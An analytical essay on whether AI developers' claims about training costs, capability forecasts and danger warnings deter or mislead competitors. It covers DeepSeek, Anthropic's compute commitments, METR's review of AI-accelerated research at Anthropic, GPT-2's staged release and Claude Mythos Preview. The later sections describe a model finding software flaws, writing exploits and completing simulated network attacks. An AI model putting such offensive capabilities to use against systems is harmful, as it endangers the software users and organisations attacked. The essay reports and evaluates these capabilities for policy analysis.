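An incumbent that has built nothing faces the full cost of 40 per unit, so it would scale back its plan if it had to share the market. Once it has paid for the capacity, it only has to cover the running cost of 10 per unit, so it uses all the capacity it has built. Building ahead also costs the incumbent little in this example. It earns 896 from 32 units, compared with 900 from the 30 units it would have chosen with no potential rival and 400 if it shared the market.

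Most of the best-known investment figures in AI were intentions when executives announced them. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a company that "intends to invest" $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That August, Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres before long, according to Fortune (2025). In September, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but it settled for $30 billion of shares the following February. Other plans became contracts, such as OpenAI's 2025 agreement to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

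Anthropic's obligations are easier to judge, because it had to list them in its filing to sell shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* puts the total at $900.9 billion as of 10 November 2026, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

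These contracts are close to sunk capacity, because a company that must pay for computers anyway has reason to cut its prices before it lets them stand idle. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, and quotes the company's warning that its obligations may rest on "revenue expectations that may not be realized". A rival could take those figures as a sign that Anthropic would struggle to survive a long price war.

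OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. New developers could rent some of the rest, and they would lose less if they failed than if they had bought their own hardware. Epoch thought the leaders' share might grow substantially, which would make it harder for new developers to enter.

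### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded in July 2023, published the best-known evidence against the high-cost view. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. It based this figure on 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent had spent more than $500 million on chips alone. DeepSeek later said that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025, cost another $294,000 in computing.

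Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with Altman's "more than" $100 million for GPT-4, implying that DeepSeek had cut the cost to about a twentieth. This was a poor comparison, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years earlier and nobody outside the company knew what Altman's figure included. In an essay that January, Amodei made a better comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that trend alone would have cut the cost of a similar model to about $11 million nine months later. DeepSeek spent about half that on a model that Amodei considered weaker.

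Amodei was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But he did so by revealing that one of the best models in the world had cost far less than $100 million. It would be odd to disclose that if he wanted start-ups to think that competing was hopeless.

Investors barely reacted when DeepSeek first published its figure, but they did a month later, after R1 had shown how good the company's models were and its chatbot had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock-market history at that point. Nvidia sells the chips that make up much of the cost of AI, and its shareholders had evidently been counting on that cost to stay high. The shares had recovered by the summer, and the biggest technology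 companies kept increasing their spending on data centres.

### What a training run cost by 2026

In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars, "though future models will be much bigger" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 4 December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that outside estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

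DeepSeek's figures allow a rough conversion into dollars. Pre-training takes about six operations for every active parameter and every token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is 30 times as large as DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's price per operation, it would cost about $170 million, far less than the billions Amodei had forecast. Anthropic's actual price per operation may differ, but it would have to be about six times DeepSeek's for such a run to cost even $1 billion.

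*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $170 million training run would take less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, other models and serving customers. On the same trend, Anthropic would have spent about $7 billion on computing in all of 2025, so probably no Claude model that year cost $10 billion to train. Amodei was probably wrong about the cost of a single model but roughly right about how fast a leading developer's spending would grow.

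Kaplan's statement covers most models but not all. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the count of operations includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model improves by practising tasks. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Reinforcement learning also helps to explain how developers got so much from runs of this size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training results, yet their scores on Anthropic's own capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Altman defended the New Delhi remark by saying that pre-training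 at the frontier is expensive, but on this evidence pre-training no longer decides which model is best.

If claims about cost discouraged new AI developers, secrecy about training compute may have discouraged them more. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI companies usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing it would have some downside for Anthropic, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). As long as outsiders guessed too high, Anthropic could leave them discouraged without saying anything false. Secrecy also has an innocent explanation, since the figure shows competitors how efficient a company's methods are. McCandlish gave a political reason for ending the secrecy, saying that legal thresholds based on compute would miss capable models.

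The news could encourage a start-up, because money matters less than it had thought, or discourage it, because it may need methods that Anthropic has not published.

### Who entered anyway

Altman's remark did not stop people from trying. The French company Mistral raised €105 million the same month, when it was four weeks old. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, the month that High-Flyer founded DeepSeek. In India, the head of Tech Mahindra answered Altman with "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED", and his company released a small Hindi model a year later. Sarvam AI started in the summer of 2023 and had raised $41 million by December, some of it from Anandan's firm, Peak XV. None of the Indian models has matched OpenAI's best, so Altman's prediction has held up.

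More developers now release strong open-weight models. The timeline of important releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists models from two companies in 2023, Meta and Mistral, and from six in 2025: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenAI.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how closely open-weight models follow the leaders. For each one, he counted the time from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

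| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the followers' models, was 93 days behind the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The true gap is probably longer, because the leading companies hold models that they have not released. Still, the gap has stayed at a few months since 2024, while the leaders' spending has multiplied. The followers' models have also become more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, whereas by August 2026 Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do much of the coding work that had made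 Anthropic rich.

Entry can be expensive even when the lag is short. Followers can copy published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models, so others have already paid for part of what they need. Several followers, including Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, are established companies that can fund AI from their other businesses, so a remark about $10 million was unlikely to worry them.

Venture funding has become concentrated in a few AI developers. Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups, counted about $300 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received $172 billion of it, or 57 percent. New companies could still raise large sums, but mostly if famous researchers ran them. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2024 and 2025, each raised at least $1 billion before they had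 a product.

Some developers gave up. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Character.AI stopped training its own large models in 2024, and its interim chief executive said that doing so had become insanely expensive. Their exits are good evidence that the costs were real. But both companies knew those costs from their own spending, so the exits provide almost no evidence of how competitors' claims about cost affected developers.

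Nobody can count the would-be founders who were deterred by hearing that competing was hopeless. High costs and exaggerated claims about costs would also have much the same result, a small number of very well-funded companies. The DeepSeek episode comes closest to a test, because it suddenly lowered what many people thought a good model cost. If exaggerated beliefs about cost had been holding developers back, some should have entered the field soon afterwards.

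At least one company entered the field after DeepSeek reported training a model for $5.6 million. Reflection AI, an American start-up that had been building coding tools, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train open-weight models, and its chief executive called the Chinese models a wake-up call. But raising that much suggests the company didn't think $5.6 million would be enough. Investors were also putting large sums into every kind of AI company that year, so more start-ups would probably have appeared even without DeepSeek. If claims about cost kept anyone out, they most likely kept out small, little-known teams that needed outside money, and such teams leave the least evidence.

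### Investors and suppliers as the intended audience

Large cost claims make more sense as a way to raise money than as a way to discourage rivals. In spring 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that it would need to spend $1 billion over 18 months on its next frontier model. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It wrote this privately for investors, so rivals were not the audience. Amodei was also speaking to a potential investor when he forecast $100 billion training runs, since the podcast's host, Nicolai Tangen, runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

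Suppliers need persuading as well. Chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, and their owners want to know that someone will pay for the output. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion, mainly for chip factories. The blog Astral Codex Ten showed how one might arrive at such a number. By its rough figures, GPT-3 cost $4 million and GPT-4 cost $100 million, 25 times as much. An "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5 implied another 25-fold rise, and two more would bring the cost to $1.6 trillion. In August 2025 Altman told reporters, "We have better models, and we just can’t offer them", because OpenAI lacked the capacity. A company gains little by admitting this to customers or rivals, but the admission can help persuade lenders and chipmakers that more capacity would be used.

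The pitch has worked for Anthropic at least. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute from growing.

Claims about cost that are aimed at investors could still deter new developers, because start-ups have to ask many of the same people for money. A venture capitalist who believes that nobody can catch up will not fund an attempt. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back certain competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Such a request is much better evidence that a company wants to limit its rivals' funding than any public remark about training costs, but it had limited success. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia, which both owned stakes in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

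## Do claims about capabilities and their limits mislead rivals?

A developer knows what its unreleased models can do months before anyone else, so its claims about capability could mislead a rival more easily than its claims about cost. Playing down what is possible may make competitors complacent, while exaggerating progress may persuade them that they are too late.

### The end of the giant models

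In April 2023, at the MIT event where he said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, Sam Altman said that AI had reached "the end of the era where it’s gonna be these giant models", as Meyer (2023) transcribed it. He said OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways". He also responded to an open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems. An early draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and Altman replied, "We are not and won't for some time", according to Fox News.

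A competitor that believed the first remark might have stopped building larger models while OpenAI carried on. But the remark could also have encouraged small teams, because the "other ways" might be cheaper. If Altman wanted to keep competitors out, it would be odd to make that remark alongside the claim about cost.

Altman was also saying less than the headlines suggested. Neowin reports that he compared the interest in parameter counts, the usual measure of a model's size, to the "gigahertz race" of the 1990s and 2000s, when chipmakers competed on clock speed. He was largely right about size. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model, but it charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o and withdrew the model from them that July. But anyone who took Altman to mean that developers would stop using ever more computing power was badly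 misled. Less than two years after his remarks, OpenAI announced the $500 billion Stargate project.

The denial about GPT-5 also fits what happened next. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder (2023) points out that the denial contradicted a February 2023 analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, but the bank's analysts were outsiders. Altman did qualify the denial by adding that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4". He was probably addressing the public and the people who had signed the letter, since OpenAI would have nothing to pause if it wasn't training a new model.

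No major competitor seems to have changed course. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Meta's largest Llama model grew from 70 billion parameters in July 2023 to 405 billion a year later, and xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024. Altman's point was also largely public already. In 2022 Google's DeepMind had published an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, beat one with 280 billion. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, responded to Altman by describing other approaches that researchers were already exploring, according to IAPP's *OpenAI CEO says AI advancement requires new ideas* (2023).

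By November 2024 Altman was denying that AI progress had reached a limit. After the press reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped, he posted, "there is no wall". The claim suited OpenAI, which needed investors to keep paying for data centres, but it was also a fair description of the next two years.

### A warning to start-ups

In April 2024 Altman told the podcast 20VC that start-ups could bet on models staying about as good as they were or on models improving quickly. He thought too many were making the first bet by building products that patched the current models' weaknesses. When OpenAI improved its models, he said, "we're going to steamroll you".

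This could be an attempt to scare off competitors, but OpenAI's interests also partly matched those of its listeners. Many of these start-ups paid to use OpenAI's models, so it would lose customers if they failed. It wanted them to build products that would sell better as the models improved, and that was good advice for them too. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, cheap talk can be informative when interests partly match, though only vaguely. Altman did not list the weaknesses that OpenAI was about to fix, though such a list would have been far more useful to a founder.

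Founders had already seen the danger for themselves. Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, was valued at $1.5 billion in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and Jasper was cutting staff by the following summer.

Investors kept funding companies that built on other firms' models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, raised $60 million four months after the warning and $2.3 billion in November 2025. OpenAI's start-up fund had been an early investor. Cursor became more useful whenever the models improved, so its success is consistent with Altman's advice. But the advice was incomplete, because OpenAI and Anthropic later released coding agents that competed directly with Cursor. Some founders may have dropped an idea after hearing the podcast, but funding figures cannot distinguish them from founders who dropped one after seeing ChatGPT.

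### Products shown early

Developers often show a product months before customers can use it, as IBM and Microsoft did.

| Product | First shown | Available to paying customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 2 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o's new voice mode | 13 May 2024 | From 24 September 2024 | 4 months |
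| OpenAI's reasoning model o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |

All four products arrived, so none was vaporware in the strict sense. The demonstrations were sometimes better than the products. Google's video of Gemini seemed to show a conversation with the model about what a camera was filming, but Google had given the model still images and written prompts. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 5 percent the day after the launch.

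OpenAI's preview of o3 in December changed what outsiders thought AI could do. Epoch AI lists the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as 2 percent before the preview and 24 percent after it. The version that OpenAI released in April scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test and had tuned the released model for speed and cost, so the December score was real but came from a system that customers could not buy.

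Sora is the best case for studying rivals, because they had ten months to respond between its preview and its release. Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou all made competing video generators available in June 2024. If the preview affected these companies at all, it probably sped them up by showing that the technology worked and that people wanted it. The clearest case of someone holding back an investment came from outside the AI industry. The film-maker Tyler Perry said he had paused an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing what Sora could do.

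### Forecasts and the size of the market

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can). He added that AI agents might "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" that year, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months.

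Forecasts that AI in general will soon be powerful are more useful for attracting investors and recruits than for competing against rivals, because they make every AI company look more valuable. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round and Anthropic raised $3.5 billion. The forecasts may not have influenced either deal, since both companies could also show investors fast-growing sales.

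The same is true of Anthropic's reported estimate of its market. In August 2026, the company was reported to be preparing to present investors with a figure of more than $30 trillion, about the yearly output of the American economy. Karpf treated the figure as boasting. Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 percent of that estimate. Nobody can prove the estimate wrong, because it has no date and depends on which work one imagines AI doing. A rival that believed it would have more reason to enter the market. However, the companies able to compete at the frontier had committed their money long before August, so any effect on entry would be hard to find.

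A forecast with a date carries more risk for the speaker. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI predicted that AI would design and train its successors by March 2028. A week earlier, Anthropic had called the same development plausible but uncertain, according to The Star. Anthropic's caution would be hard to explain if the companies were simply competing to impress investors before selling shares.

### How accurate were they?

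In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from his own March 2025 article, his answers to a forecasting panel he joined that August, and predictions by AI researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Most of these people expected slower progress than occurred.

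| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
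| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic and suggested that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code fits that rule. In August 2026, about 17 months after he made it, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But Amodei's forecast was not limited to Anthropic, which is not a typical employer of programmers.

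AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades forecasts more harshly. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed, including Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are the most likely to fail. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd counts it as nearly right. Intelligibberish gave Altman's forecast about agents four points out of ten, judging it early rather than wrong.

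Whether a year's delay matters depends on who is listening. Someone preparing for the social effects of AI would have done better to believe Altman than the superforecasters. But suppose a start-up could sell a tool that fixes a weakness in today's models, and a developer says its next model will remove that weakness in six months. If removing it really takes 18 months, a founder who believed the developer has given up a year of sales. Small errors in timing made early announcements valuable to Microsoft, and Todd's "slightly too optimistic" is compatible with errors of that size.

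His comparison has other limits. Much of it concerns test scores, on which AI has improved fastest, while the leaders' most commercial forecasts were about businesses. Todd agrees that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. The forecasts also depend on one another, because a single surprise, such as the success of reasoning models, would make most of them too low at once. And outsiders did not always underestimate progress. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, though the median was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

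### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's account of its progress erred towards caution. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two "plausible". METR, the outside evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

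The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its findings on the same subject, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

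METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Most of its team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The August sentence may therefore have been literally true, but it was misleading because readers could not tell that Anthropic's estimate was so close to the threshold.

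How fast the research seems also depends on the measure. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, showed that this could be compatible with progress that is only twice as fast. Better methods are just one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so she estimated that doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour:

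speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)², so between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

She raised this to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. So Anthropic could have described the same situation to investors as "12 times" or to regulators as "less than two" without lying to either.

It is harder to show that anyone was deceived. A month after the report, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei named AI's acceleration of its own development as his first concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in late September, while the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected no more than 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" and outsiders had not believed them. Kartik's model predicts this problem for honest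 speakers whose listeners expect exaggeration.

Anthropic kept rivals uninformed more successfully by withholding information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but not which methods worked or where the bottlenecks were. The redactions openly protect a commercial lead, but a company that sincerely feared everyone was moving too fast would also make them, so they don't reveal which motive mattered more.

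### Which way the errors run

Self-interested executives would be too optimistic in front of investors, and AI executives were, by months rather than decades. A self-interested company would also report a figure just below a threshold that would create new obligations for it, as Anthropic did. But sincere executives would probably have been too optimistic as well, since the people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to run an AI company. Anthropic's reported figure also has an innocent explanation, because the company believed its estimate was too high.

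The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any mistake can look strategic if overstatement impresses investors and understatement reassures regulators or lulls rivals. A fairer test is whether developers' forecasts were less accurate than those of people with less to gain. On the pace of progress, they were more accurate. A competitor that dismissed the developers' forecasts as sales talk and planned around the expert consensus would have been further from the truth. Developers had the best opportunity to mislead on details such as release dates, the computing power behind a demonstration, or whether an estimate was above or below two.

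## Do warnings of danger hold rivals back or spur them on?

A developer that warns of a dangerous new capability also reveals that it has built a model with that capability. A rival may hold back because it shares the worry or thinks it has fallen too far behind, or it may hurry to build something similar. OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 are the best-known models that developers withheld for fear of misuse.

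### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 and published only the smallest one, which was less than a tenth the size. It worried that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI said it was not sure that withholding the model was right and called the decision an experiment. It expected that some researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped a delay would give them and governments time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

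Outsiders trained their own versions before then. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others he changed his mind, reasoning that a later model might really be dangerous and that researchers should get used to being careful. His copy was also weaker than the original. On 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that many others could do the same.

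By August Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and in October Google published one about seven times the size, including its weights. OpenAI's warning clearly did not hold these companies back, but there is little sign that it spurred them on either. Researchers already knew in 2018 that larger language models performed better, and Nvidia wanted to demonstrate its chips. OpenAI's published paper on how GPT-2 worked was also more useful to imitators than the warning. Leahy is the only developer known to have held back because of OpenAI's arguments.

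In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because only the smaller versions had been public and machine-written text is hard to detect. But no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release, so the warning was probably too pessimistic about GPT-2 itself. It was more accurate about the technology. In May 2024 OpenAI reported disrupting five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though none had reached a large audience.

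### What Anthropic announced about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, states that the company's safety policy did not require it to restrict access.

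Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the technical evidence. They described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Finding it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. They also tested whether the model could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's previous best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a real user's computer.

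Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. For some of these, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. If anyone changed the document, the code would no longer match. Anthropic promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash proves only that a file existed, not that it described a real flaw. But the promised release would let readers check a claim they had to take on trust in April, so Anthropic would have risked embarrassment by inventing flaws.

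Rivals could learn a good deal from the announcement even without these details. It included benchmark scores and described Anthropic's search method, which was little more than asking many copies of the model to look for flaws in different files. Carlini and his colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to write exploits, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A rival already improving its models in these areas could infer that it would soon have the same capability and face the same problem.

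### Was the warning accurate?

Independent tests broadly confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

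A newer version did better in May, completing the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated writing exploits from finding flaws. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models got similar test scores. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview and that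 others were too easy to tell the models apart.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was paying for much of the search, and people spending as much on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, got five reports from Mythos Preview. One described a minor flaw and four were false alarms.

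Anthropic had also predicted that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, and they did. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute had estimated in February that these capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The institute then found both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above that trend. GPT-5.5's general release caused no disaster, which some people took as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits and had safeguards that blocked many dangerous requests. Its release is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without such safeguards.

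The warning was accurate about the model's ability to write exploits, but its claim about finding flaws is harder to verify. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to write exploits as a main reason for restricting the model, and that is also the claim with the best independent support.

### Was it good publicity?

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He had a commercial reason to say so, and OpenAI had given a similar warning itself. In February, Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach a "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its safeguards for that model as precautionary, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

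Altman's description is nonetheless partly right. The announcement in which Anthropic told readers about the danger also told them about the product. It named some of the world's largest companies as partners, claimed the highest scores of any model on several tests of coding, a skill that ordinary business customers pay for, and gave the price at which participants could keep using the model once their credits ran out. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. That objection became much weaker when the AI Security Institute published its results.

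Anthropic could have reported the flaws only in private, which would have produced less publicity but reached fewer defenders. Carlini and his colleagues advised every organisation to install security updates faster and to start searching for flaws with models already on sale, and only a public announcement could spread that advice widely. Some of the news was already public, because a draft blog post about the model's risks had leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

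Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else when it restricted the model. The cost is hard to estimate, because serving the model to everyone would have used a lot of computing power, and $100 million of credits at list price costs Anthropic less than $100 million. Talk of danger can also hurt the speaker, and in June the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

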